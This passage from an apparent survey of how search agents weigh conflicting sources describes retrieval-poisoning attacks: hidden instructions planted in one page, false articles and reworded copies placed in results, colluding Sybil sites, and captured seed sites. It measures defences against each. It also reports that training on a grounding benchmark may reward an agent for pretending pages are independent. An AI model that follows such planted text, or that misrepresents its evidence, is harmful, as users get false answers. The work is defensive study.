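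The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten pages when one page contained hidden instructions. Another model scored the biographies out of 100. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted falsehoods.

| Method | Nothing planted | Attack in the top result | Attack in the tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
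| ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG resisted the attack about as well as RobustRAG and wrote much better biographies. It guarantees that if at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction detector is accurate enough, the chance of a planted page getting into the chosen group shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows. With a perfect detector, the method would work as long as fewer than half the pages were planted.

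The guarantee requires a highly accurate detector, though. With eight honest pages, the detector must wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of honest pairs as contradictory, and with 80 honest pages, fewer than about 0.6%. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Accuracy is not quite the same measure as the rate of false contradictions, but these scores make it doubtful that the guarantee applies in practice. The experimental results are better evidence that the method works.

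Both methods assume that the search engine returns only a few planted pages. That may be true of a well-run search engine on an ordinary question, but attackers can write text to match a question, and agents often retrieve the same editable pages repeatedly. Shen and colleagues treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have fought manipulation for decades, while Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it. Using rank only to break ties, as ReliabilityRAG does when it searches for the largest group, seems a sensible compromise.

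Shen and colleagues also assume that a planted page will contradict the honest ones. They reason that an attacker who promotes a product must change the answer. But the page about the invented Mexican restaurant in Austin didn't contradict the honest pages, which recommended other restaurants. A detector that looks for contradictions might well miss such a page.

Neither guarantee protects against honest mistakes. If seven pages repeat one mistaken news report, the mistake will win the vote. A vote can also suppress a valid correction. On the day a manufacturer recalls a valve, one page may report the recall while nine older pages still list the valve as safe. An agent should therefore check a dated, specific correction at its source before letting older pages outvote it.

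Reading pages separately can fail when a question needs several of them. If one page gives a drug's dose and another lists who should not take it, the model may never combine the two. RobustRAG can read pages in small groups, but larger groups mean fewer votes, so each planted page can corrupt a larger share of them.

Designers can make the vote more meaningful by counting origins instead of pages. Suppose the seven pages behind the winning answer in the 7–2–1 example have only three origins, while the other three pages are independent of each other. The vote is then 3–2–1, and an attacker who replaces one of the three origins with one that supports the second answer makes it 2–3–1. Even this count assumes that the attacker can't create new origins, which is hard to ensure on the web because one person can run any number of sites.

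## Why some sources must be trusted in advance

An agent that traces pages to their origins still has to trust the archive that dated them, and one that confirms a doctor's licence has to trust the medical register. Levy argues that every cue depends on prior trust in this way. People do use Goldman's cues and can gain knowledge with them, but only by extending trust from sources they already trust to new ones.

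Levy's case is particularly strong for agreement among experts. Agreement counts for more when experts are independent, but scientists also have to depend on each other. A biologist who doesn't specialize in evolutionary theory still relies on it, and ignores lines of research that colleagues have abandoned. The right amount of deference varies even between branches of one discipline, so Levy thinks only an insider can tell a healthy consensus from groupthink. A reviewer suggested checking whether experts belong to a long tradition of training and citation. Levy replies that this check exposes cranks but not sophisticated imitators, who claim to be the tradition's true heirs.

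Judging a source's interests can take expertise too. The tobacco industry funded much research, some of it on real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy says an outsider could not easily see why this money was corrupting when government research grants were not. An outsider who judges such matters alone is doing much the same thing as an expert who trespasses on another field, but has less training than the expert.

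If Levy is right, the two sides of a lasting dispute may be equally diligent. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* both respond sensibly to a caption that gives an expert's job title, since each group trusts its own outlet to pick good experts. Similarly, two agents with identical instructions but different starting sources could check credentials, funding and agreement with equal care and reach opposite answers.

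### Subjects where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks where this problem is worst. Anyone can tell whether a mechanic has got a car running again, but most people can't tell a good proof in number theory from machine-made garbage. Nguyen calls a subject subtle if it has no test whose result an ordinary adult could read. (Which subjects are subtle depends on who is looking, and a current model can check many proofs.)

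A subtle subject may still be connected to one that has such a test. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work, so an outsider has some reason to trust particle physicists. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. Nguyen calls a subtle subject with no such connection a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts. The most likely examples are morality and art. High finance before the mortgage crash may have come close, because outsiders found it so hard to check.

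Michael Cholbi argues that moral experts are useless because anyone able to recognise one doesn't need one. Nguyen replies that most people are partial experts. Someone whose moral judgement is generally good but slow can notice that a friend reaches the same conclusions faster, and can rely on that friend in an emergency.

The same process makes bad judgement worse. A committed racist will choose advisers who seem wise to a racist, and will grow more confident when they agree. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it requires neither laziness nor malice. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, listening to everybody equally helped only when confident people tended to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

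On a cognitive island, people with different views will never agree on who the experts are. So if a user asks an agent whether a tax is fair, the agent shouldn't report the view of the philosopher it finds most convincing as the expert answer. It can instead explain which answers follow from which moral starting points.

### Where the first trust could come from

Anderson is more hopeful. According to Levy, she thinks citizens can already tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, and that the main danger is that they become less inclined to use this ability. She therefore recommends more dialogue between political camps and exposure to a wider range of information. If she is right, agents have an advantage, because a designer can make an agent run the same checks every time. On Levy's own view, though, running the checks more often won't help an agent that starts out trusting the wrong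 sources.

Johnny Brennan, who is more cautiously optimistic, suggests that people study how they judge experts so they can learn to choose better. This is easier with an agent, because a designer can give it hundreds of disputes that have since been settled and count how often it trusted the wrong side.

Goldman answers that novices can check some experts' track records and then use those experts to find others. Nguyen extends this to whole fields. Planes rarely crash, so an outsider has reason to trust aeronautical engineering's standards, and therefore its licences and peer review. A few visible results can support trust in thousands of people whom the outsider could never assess individually.

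Levy accepts that this works for simple repairs, but says that in disputed subjects we have to trust whoever compiled the record. That seems right, and it means an agent's checks always start from some trust. But some starting points are better than others. People would find it hard to keep trusting aeronautical engineering if planes kept crashing, but they may keep trusting a guru whatever happens.

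### Letting the sources rate each other

Truth discovery is a family of methods for judging sources without trusting any of them in advance. A program receives a table of which source gave which answer to which question, and works out from the table alone which sources to believe. A simple version has four steps:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Score each answer by the share of the total weight that belongs to the sources giving it.
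3. Set each source's weight to the average score of its answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Truth discovery gives more weight to sources whose answers others support, and to answers that come from those sources. This can work well when sources err independently, because careful sources keep arriving at the same right answers while careless ones make different mistakes. If two sites contradict each other on a question that no other site answers, a simple vote is tied, but truth discovery gives more weight to the site that others have supported on other questions.

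Suppose seven sites each answer five questions. Three are honest and get everything right. The other four belong to one owner and all give the same false answers. The false answers start with 57% of the weight. Each of the owner's sites then gets a weight of 0.57 and each honest site 0.43, which raises the false answers' share to 64%. Every round multiplies the odds in their favour by 4/3, so their share approaches 100% and the program accepts all five.

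Knowing some of the answers can prevent this. If the agent has already settled two of the questions, it can fix the score of a right answer at 1 and a wrong answer at 0 for those two. The colluders then lose weight, and the true answers outweigh the false ones on the other three questions as well. But the owner can respond by answering the two known questions correctly and lying only about the rest. The table shows the share of weight behind the false answers to the unsettled questions.

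| Version | First count | Second count | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers known | 57% | 64% | 100% |
| Two known, colluders get them wrong | 57% | 41% | 0% |
| Two known, colluders get them right | 57% | 60% | 62% |

The owner can also add more sites. With eight colluders instead of four, the false answers would get 60% of the weight even if the colluders got both known questions wrong, because they would still agree with each other on the other three. The agent can prevent this by rating sources only on the known questions. This method doesn't help in the last row, where all seven sites have perfect records and the false answers win by four votes to three.

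Colluding sites can pass the test only if they know the answers or can copy them, so the agent should choose questions whose answers became known only after the sites had published theirs. An expert source could still pass every test and then lie about a question that matters.

A RAG system can run truth discovery on the text it retrieves. The model reads each source separately and extracts its answers to a set of questions, leaving blank any the source doesn't answer. The program uses these answers to estimate a weight for each source, then applies the weights when it counts the sources' votes on the user's question. However, most websites answer few of the same questions, so the weights may rest on very little evidence. The program will also count the model's misreadings as the source's errors. Recognised copies from the same origin should count only once.

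### When identities are free

The owner of the four sites was carrying out a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of reputation rules, the symmetric ones, can't resist such attacks. These rules score the members of a network using only the pattern of their ratings of each other, not the members' names. Loiseau (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Network Economics*, gives a stronger result, that every symmetric rule fails even when the attacker can add only one extra identity.

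The reason is clearest when the attacker can create any number of identities. The attacker can then copy the entire network, with a fake member for every real one and the same ratings between them. A symmetric rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it gives the most trusted member and its fake counterpart the same score.

Measuring trust from a fixed starting member breaks the symmetry between real members and an attacker's copies of them, because the attacker can copy the starting member's ratings but can't take its place. In one such rule, max-flow, each rating is like a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust it expresses. A member's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the starting member. If honest members' ratings of the attacker's sites have a total capacity of 2, none of those sites can score more than 2, however highly they rate each other.

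Loiseau describes max-flow as value-sybilproof, meaning that no fake identity can score higher than the attacker could have scored without it, but not rank-sybilproof, so the attacker may still overtake another member. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes it as both, but a small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the starting member rates V at 3 and W at 1, and V rates W at 3. W then scores 4 and V scores 3. If V withdraws its rating, W drops to 1 and V overtakes it. A rule called PathRank avoids this by scoring each member on the single best path from the starting member, so V can only harm members that already rank below it.

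Stannat and colleagues also point out that limiting each identity's score doesn't limit the total. A thousand fake sites could each score 2, so the limit doesn't protect an agent that adds up their votes. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009), Tran, Min and colleagues make all the votes share the same capacity on their way to a trusted collector. An attacker can't get more bogus votes through than it has links to the honest network, however many identities it has.

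The theorem applies only to rules that use ratings alone. An agent can also break the symmetry by checking some claims itself, but the checked claims then become its starting point. Levy similarly concludes that people need a starting point before they can use the cues.

### TrustRank

Search engines have long faced a practical version of this problem, because spammers build pages that link to each other in order to rise in the results. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) have an expert inspect a small number of sites and use the reputable ones as seeds. The seeds start with some trust and all other sites with none, and a modified form of PageRank then spreads trust along the links to find other good sites. The method relies on good sites seldom linking to spam, according to *Topical TrustRank* (2006), which presents a later version that takes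 subject matter into account.

In a typical version,

trust in a site = 0.85 × trust arriving through links + 0.15 × the site's share of the starting trust

In TrustRank, each site divides the trust it passes on equally among the sites it links to. A new page gets no trust unless a chain of links leads to it from a seed site, whereas ordinary PageRank gives every page a share of the starting score, so spammers can gain by creating pages. With fewer than 200 seed sites, Gyöngyi and colleagues could filter out spam from a significant part of the web as indexed by the AltaVista search engine.

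TrustRank isn't sybilproof, though. A spammer whose page receives some trust can increase it by adding a second page and having the two link only to each other. The trust then circulates between them, and the first page ends up with 3.6 times what it would have had alone. But with these numbers, a group of fake pages can never hold more than 6.7 times the trust that enters it from outside. To gain more, the spammer has to get more links from real sites.

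A research agent could use TrustRank's method with citations in place of links, but it would need to read the text around each citation, because a source may cite another to criticise it. Reputable sources also sometimes repeat mistakes. TrustRank was designed to find spam, which is easier than finding falsehoods.

### An agent's seed sources

Few agents run TrustRank, but every agent has seed sources, even if nobody chose them deliberately. They come from four places:

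- In training, the model learned to prefer some publishers to others.
- The developer may list sites to favour or block, or connect the agent to particular databases. These choices are the easiest to inspect.
- The search engine's ranking largely determines which pages the agent sees. The company that runs the engine can change the ranking without telling the agent's developer.
- The user may upload documents or name preferred outlets.

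Users are entitled to decide whose taste in restaurants they share, but their choice of sources on matters of fact can mislead an agent. Marchal and colleagues expect future agents to remember users' preferences over long periods and adapt to them. An agent that learned which sources a user trusts and always searched those first would speed up the formation of the echo chambers that Nguyen describes.

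A designer should choose seeds, the sources an agent trusts in advance, separately for each subject and record what the agent should trust each one for. A medical register is a good seed for checking whether a doctor has a licence, but not whether the doctor's treatment works. The best seeds have results that outsiders can see, or publish enough data for the agent to recalculate their figures. They should also have different owners and different weaknesses, so that they are less likely to all be wrong in the same way.

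To audit the list, the designer can remove one seed at a time and run the agent on a fixed set of questions. If an answer changes when a seed is removed, the agent was relying on that seed alone, and somebody should check the answer by other means. The designer can also run the agent from two lists with no sites in common. If the answers differ, at least one list is misleading the agent. Matching answers are reassuring but not conclusive, because both lists may reflect the same popular error.

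### When somebody captures a seed

An attacker who takes over a seed, as the airline scammers did with government and university websites, gains its trust and can pass that trust on to other sites.

The more seeds an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one is compromised. If each of 20 seeds has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being compromised is 33%, but the chance of at least two is only 6%. An agent can therefore protect itself considerably by requiring that support for important claims trace back to two different seeds. This helps less if the seeds share an owner or run on the same software, since one break-in might then compromise several.

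The agent should also record which seed its trust in each source came from. If a developer discovers that a seed has been captured, the agent can then withdraw the trust that depended on it and recalculate the rest. Nobody can do this for trust that the model acquired in training, which is a good reason to keep explicit lists instead.

### Memory against retrieved pages

Agents consult a model's memory more than any other source they trust in advance, and designers have to decide what happens when a page contradicts it. They can treat memory as one more source and measure its reliability separately by subject and by the age of the fact. Suppose the model is right about 90% of long-settled facts but only 60% of facts that may have changed in the past year. Suppose also that it is contradicted by a page from a source that asserts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

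| Independent pages against memory | Chance that memory is right, settled fact | Chance that memory is right, recent fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| One | 79% | 39% |
| Two | 62% | 22% |
| Three | 41% | 11% |

One ordinary page is enough reason for an agent to abandon its memory of a recent fact, but it should need three pages for a settled fact. Always preferring the page, or always preferring memory, would be wrong for one of these two kinds of fact.

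The agent should write down its answer and its confidence before it opens any pages, because reading a false page can change what it appears to remember. It should give little weight to pages that just agree with its memory, since both may come from the same source, or another model may have written the page and made the same mistakes. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI now writes all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

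A disagreement is more informative, because it means the memory or the page is wrong, or the facts have changed. The agent can look for the date of a change. If it finds none, and the fact is of a kind that rarely changes, it should suspect the page.

### Accurate sources that nobody knows

Any system that spreads trust from seeds will overlook some good sources. A careful local newspaper or a specialist who writes in a minor language may have no link from a famous site, and TrustRank would give both a score of zero. If 700 of 1,000 small sites are accurate, and the seeds' links lead to 30% of the accurate sites and 5% of the others, the agent reaches 225 sites, of which 93% are accurate. It misses the other 775, of which 63% are also accurate.

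A score of zero should therefore mean "unknown", not "false". An agent can use an unknown site for leads by taking a specific claim from it and looking for a record or measurement that would confirm it. It can also set aside a small share of its searches for sites that its seeds don't lead to, check some of their claims, and add the results to its track records. Otherwise a new site could never earn trust, and the agent would never find out how many good sites it was missing.

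Levy thinks the best remedy would come from institutions rather than from individual hearers. As societies became larger and more anonymous, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, and trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules filled part of the gap. Levy wants similar institutions for knowledge, so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely, but warns that whoever ran them would be tempted to abuse their power. An association that inspected its members' methods could vouch for an accurate local newspaper that no famous site had noticed. The agent would then have to treat the association as a seed and audit it as carefully as its other seeds.

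## Reaching a verdict and testing the agent

By the time an agent has checked what it can, traced pages to their origins and looked into the people behind them, it may have a dozen observations about a single question. It can turn them into an answer in eight steps:

1. Before opening any page, write down an answer from memory, how confident it is, and how bad a wrong answer would be for the user.
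2. Search for both possible answers, and note which query led to each page.
3. Work out whether the pages really contradict each other, and if so why.
4. Test the claims that it can check itself.
5. Group the pages by origin.
6. For each origin, find out who is speaking, whether they know the subject, how often they have been right and what they stand to gain. Express all this as one likelihood ratio, and move it closer to 1 if the page could be a fake.
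7. Multiply the ratios, and compare the result with the confidence that the question requires.
8. Answer, search further, report the disagreement or decline. Keep a record to compare with the outcome if it becomes known.

The agent should give each origin one ratio, rather than one per cue, because the cues overlap. A professor's degree, university post and prizes largely reflect the same ability, so an agent that multiplied a ratio for each would count that ability three times. If the agent has a long track record for a source on similar claims, it should rely mainly on that, since credentials mostly help it guess what the record would show.

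### A supplement said to work

Suppose a user asks whether a supplement improves sleep. The agent starts at even odds and finds eight pages.

| Source | Verdict | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's review | Doesn't work | 1/6 |
| Trial paid for by the manufacturer | Works | 1.2 |
| Five articles reporting the trial | Works | 1 each |
| Anonymous comment | Works | 1 |

These ratios are invented. The first assumes that the regulator finds no benefit for 15% of the supplements that work and 90% of those that don't. The second assumes that a manufacturer publishes a favourable trial for 96% of the supplements that work and 80% of those that don't. The articles add nothing because their writers didn't check the trial, and someone could have posted the comment whether or not the supplement works.

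Multiplying gives odds of 1 × 1/6 × 1.2 = 0.2, or 1 to 5, so the supplement has about a 17% chance of working. A simple count would have favoured it seven to one. If the agent had treated the eight pages as independent sources that each assert 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, it would have been more than 99% confident that the supplement works.

The 17% depends on the figures used to calculate it. If the ratio for the review were 1/3 instead of 1/6, the chance would be 29%. If the ratio stayed at 1/6 but only one supplement in five worked, the chance would be 5%. The agent can therefore be more confident that "no" is the more likely answer than of the exact probability.

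### A regulator's page that might be fake

Now suppose the agent hasn't confirmed that the review is the regulator's. Before reading the verdict, it puts the chance of an impersonation at 20%, and it assumes the impostor would be a rival manufacturer who says the supplement doesn't work whether or not it does. The page would then carry a negative verdict for 32% of supplements that work (80% of 15%, plus 20%) and 92% of those that don't (80% of 90%, plus 20%). The ratio between these rises from 1/6 to about 1/3, so the verdict is weaker evidence that the supplement doesn't work.

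| Chance of impersonation | Ratio for the review | Chance that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.21 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.35 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.61 | 42% |
| Certain | 1 | 55% |

Most people who would fake a regulator's page about a supplement presumably want to sell it, so they would write that it works. If all impostors were sellers, the unfavourable verdict would show that the page was genuine, and the ratio would stay at 1/6.

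A favourable review would deserve much more suspicion. A genuine one would have a likelihood ratio of 85/10, or 8.5, and together with the trial would raise the probability that the supplement works to 91%. If there were a 20% chance that a seller had faked the review, the ratio would fall to 3.1 and the probability to 79%.

### When to answer

Whether 79% or 83% is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer −λ, and declining 0. An agent whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score p − λ(1 − p), which is better than nothing when

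p > λ / (1 + λ)

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) uses this rule to train search agents. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. It is 83% confident that the supplement doesn't work, so it can tell the user that the supplement probably doesn't work. With a 20% chance of impersonation, it would be only 71% confident and should withhold the answer. A wrong phone number for an airline might do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, which would raise the threshold to 99%.

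Declining can also harm the user, however. If the user has to decide tonight and a refusal does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold drops from 80% to (4 − 0.5) / 5, or 70%.

An agent that falls short of the threshold can estimate whether further searching is worthwhile. In the version with a 20% chance of impersonation, it could look for the review on the regulator's own site. After reading the verdict, it should put the chance of a fake at 34%, because the rival would always give this verdict and the regulator would not always do so. The check therefore has a 66% chance of showing that the review is genuine, in which case answering would gain a sixth of a point on average (83% minus four times 17%). If the review is fake, the agent declines and scores nothing. This makes the check worth about 0.11 points, and the agent should make it if the effort counts for less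 than that. Looking for a sixth article about the same trial would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the decision.

The usual training score for a search agent discourages declining, because it gives 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. That makes λ zero, so any guess is worth making. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with this score and tested it on questions whose evidence they had removed. The share it declined fell from 47% to 3–14% within 100 training steps.

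Their own method sets the penalty for wrong answers, λ, at only 0.1, so answering is worthwhile whenever the agent is more than 9% confident. The resulting agent declined to answer 38% of questions when the evidence was missing and 28% when it was available, so it had not learned to distinguish the two cases well. A designer who wants an 80% threshold should probably enforce it in ordinary code, using the probability the agent calculated.

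### Reporting a disagreement

A user may learn more from a fair account of a dispute than from a refusal. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, describe a system that chooses between answering, reporting the disagreement and declining. A small model reads each retrieved passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. With M candidate answers,

belief in an answer = its score / (total score + M)

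uncertainty = M / (total score + M)

If a passage scores 8 for one of two answers and 0 for the other, the belief in the first answer is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. An irrelevant passage produces an uncertainty of 1.

The system then combines the passages one at a time. It measures conflict by multiplying the beliefs that two passages place in incompatible answers. The classical rule for combining such beliefs discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which can make a system very confident when its sources disagree most. EvidentialRAG instead adds 60% of the conflict to the uncertainty. Two passages like the one above leave an uncertainty of 0.04 if they agree and 0.42 if they contradict each other. The system answers if the uncertainty is below 0.35, reports the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines to answer at 0.65 or above.

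Hossain and colleagues compared the system with Corrective RAG, which tries to detect and repair poor retrieval, on questions with unreliable or contradictory passages. The system made unsupported claims in 34.8% of its answers, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG. It described 51.2% of real conflicts without wrongly picking a side, compared with 35.2%, but declined to answer more often, 39.2% of the time compared with 25.1%. On a set of questions without deliberate conflicts, it declined only 5.2% of the time, and its answers were almost as good as Corrective RAG's. The tests used Llama 3 models, which are now old.

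The system treats all passages as equally reliable, as its designers acknowledge, and its result depends on their order. Suppose four passages say that the supplement works and one says that it doesn't, each with a score of 8. By the published formulas, the final uncertainty is 0.48 if the dissenting passage comes last, so the system reports a disagreement. If that passage comes first, the uncertainty is 0.02 and the system answers that the supplement works. Multiplying one likelihood ratio per origin avoids both problems, since the order of multiplication makes no difference. An agent could still borrow the idea of three separate responses.

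### Why the sources disagree

Multiplying ratios makes sense only if the question has one right answer. Pages can also differ because the question was vague, the facts changed, or people reasonably disagree. In 2025 Cattan and colleagues published CONFLICTS, a set of 458 search queries that experts sorted into five types. The table gives the response each type calls for, with examples from the supplement case.

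| Type | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two pages word the same finding differently | Answer |
| Complementary information | One page gives the dose for adults and another the dose for children | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Doctors disagree about whether ten more minutes of sleep matters | Present each view neutrally |
| Outdated information | An old page says shops may sell it, a new one reports a ban | Prefer the latest information |
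| Misinformation | A page invents an official approval | Disregard the page |

Current models still find this sorting hard. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 406 of the queries and their search results. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type correctly 70.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 61.3%. The researchers also tested 11 decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0%, at a fraction of the cost. When the researchers passed the quarter of queries each decision model was least confident about to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight of the 11 combinations did about as well as Gemini alone for 25–37% of the cost.

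Knowing the correct type improves answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded in the recommended way to 87.9% of queries without being told the type and to 95.3% when told the correct one. Types predicted by a model helped less, and perhaps not at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own predictions raised the figure to 91.6%, but when a newer model graded the answers, the figure was 89.7% with those predictions and 91.1% with no type. An agent that isn't sure of the type should therefore say what the pages disagree about rather than commit to one explanation.

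Misinformation was the hardest type to assess, since CONFLICTS contains only five examples. Khatri and colleagues made 96 more by taking queries whose sources agreed and changing one page for each so that it gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 52.1% of these as misinformation, and wrongly applied that label to 3.1% of the unaltered versions. The decision models caught between 7.3% and 66.7%, and those that caught the most also raised the most false alarms. Most of these models assigned misinformation a noticeably higher probability after the change, even when they still ranked another type first. A designer could have the agent search further when that probability rises.

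An attacker might also exploit the sorting by planting a passage that calls the correct answer outdated, like those in Korn's experiment. The agent might then classify the conflict as outdated information and prefer the newer page. Khatri and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that removing all the publication dates made no significant difference to accuracy. The models therefore seem to recognise old information from its wording, which an attacker can imitate. The agent should check that the answer has really changed before it prefers the newer page.

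### Testing one cue at a time

An agent's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it uses any of these cues. The clearest test is to vary one cue, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) did this in *What Counts as Evidence?* with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one test, two sources made conflicting reports. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records. They asked separately which source had the better record.

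The table shows results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns show how many percentage points the models' choices shifted when the records were swapped and when the reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
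| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All five models could identify the source with the better record, but this had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices. The researchers don't treat any choice as correct. But if two sources are otherwise alike, an agent that must pick one should always pick the one with the better record, so the ideal effect of the swap is 100 points. Only GPT-6 Sol met that standard. Its low score in the last column is less worrying than it looks, because separate observations moved its choices by 42.3 points in another test. How much a model uses a cue therefore depends on the surrounding evidence, so a designer should test each cue in several arrangements.

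The same method exposes cues that affect an agent's choices but shouldn't. Reversing the order of the reports in the prompt moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, while swapping the sources' records moved them by 0.7.

Telling a model how to use a cue can help. Restating the relevant facts beside the question raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points over all 500 scenarios. A structured list of the same facts did no better, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence to the list raised the effect to 64.4 points. The swap still had almost no effect on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, but adding the rule to the list raised the effect of separate observations on its choices from 36.2 to 58.2 points. For one model in *Brand-as-Memory*, an instruction to consider only an article's evidence and ignore its publisher reduced the publisher's influence by 89%. These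 changes take almost no effort to try, but the designer has to repeat the test to see whether they worked.

Testers should also give the agent its evidence in the form it normally receives. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed the same false claim especially often when it appeared as the output of a lookup tool they had called themselves. A research agent reads nearly everything as tool output, so a test that pastes pages into a user's message may underestimate how credulous the agent is.

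### Planted sources and honest ones

The next test is whether the agent can still find the right answer when a false one is planted in its search results. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four miniature webs with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that models could not answer from memory. They ran each of 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first set of results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and it could search and read for up to 100 rounds. GPT-5 and the other models rarely searched much more when sources conflicted. All the models tested are well behind current ones, but the design would suit any agent, because the ordinary runs show how well the agent does without the false article.

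A defence can look good if testers count only the attacks it stops. Yang and colleagues planted up to eight reworded copies of a false claim in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the true answer in place. The table shows how defences for Qwen2.5-7B performed against eight copies. The middle column gives the share of questions that the agent answered correctly before the attack and with the false claim after it.

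| Defence | Correct answers overturned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 63.0% | 4.8% |
| Group pages with similar structure | 59.4% | 5.8% |
| Models that debate the passages | 48.4% | 2.8% |
| TrustRAG, which filters out clusters of similar passages | 22.8% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec training | 28.9% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec training with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 19.0% |

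With a single false copy planted, the debating models changed only 7.4% of their correct answers to the false one. That made them seem the best defence, but they declined to answer 76% of questions even when nobody had planted anything. EchoSpec changed 14.3% of its correct answers in the single-copy test, but it answered far more questions correctly.

The copies did most of their harm by crowding the true passage out of the top search results, and the agents stopped searching early. Agents that did retrieve the true passage were no more likely to follow eight copies than one. Testers should therefore record whether the agent ever saw the best source, because an agent that never saw it needs to search better, while one that saw it and chose wrongly needs to weigh evidence better. EchoSpec training mainly taught the model to keep searching. The trained model's accuracy was still low, but the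 questions were hard, and the small models in the study answered only 17–26% of them correctly even without an attack.

Once testers have measured both kinds of error, they can work out when a defence is worth having. Suppose one cuts false answers from 40% to 10% of attacked questions, but makes the agent decline 5% of unattacked questions, all of which it would have got right. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses four, the defence gains 1.2 points per attacked question (0.3 × 4) and loses 0.05 per unattacked one. It is therefore worth having if attackers reach more than 4% of the questions. A designer might use it for questions about phone numbers and supplements but not for those about history.

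### Checking how the agent got there

An agent can reach the right answer from bad evidence. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the cited pages did not independently support the answer, often because they repeated the same original source. In another 12.5%, the assistant encountered conflicting evidence and didn't mention it.

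From such cases the researchers built CSEG-Bench, a set of 1,160 answers with their search results. Many of the answers were rewritten by a model to contain a particular fault. A model being tested has to judge each answer by working through up to six questions:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages have independent origins?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict among the sources?
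5. Does it say which source holds which view or, if the sources agree, avoid overstating what they show?
6. If they conflict, does it weigh their authority, their dates and whether they are consistent?

An answer about the supplement that cited only the five articles would fail at the third question. The best model tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, gave the correct overall judgement 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 59.6% for GPT-OSS-120B. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model with only four billion parameters that was correct 83.9% of the time and used less than a sixth as much text per judgement as GLM-5.3-Flash. When they used the small model's judgements to train another model to write answers, the share of that model's answers that reached at least the fifth question rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

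Zhao and colleagues say that the benchmark measures how an answer uses its sources, not whether it is true. Training on it may also reward an agent for pretending that pages are independent, because an honest answer can't get past the third question when all the pages on a topic share one origin.

SeekBench looks at the whole search rather than the finished answer. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, had experts label more than 1,800 steps from 190 searches, then used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 more searches in the same way. All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B, some with extra training in search. SeekBench measures three things:

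- Groundedness is the share of reasoning steps that the retrieved evidence supports. The best score was only 0.27, from an untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.
- Recovery is how soon an agent finds good evidence after a poor start. Refining the query or following up a lead worked best, and repeating the query hardly helped.
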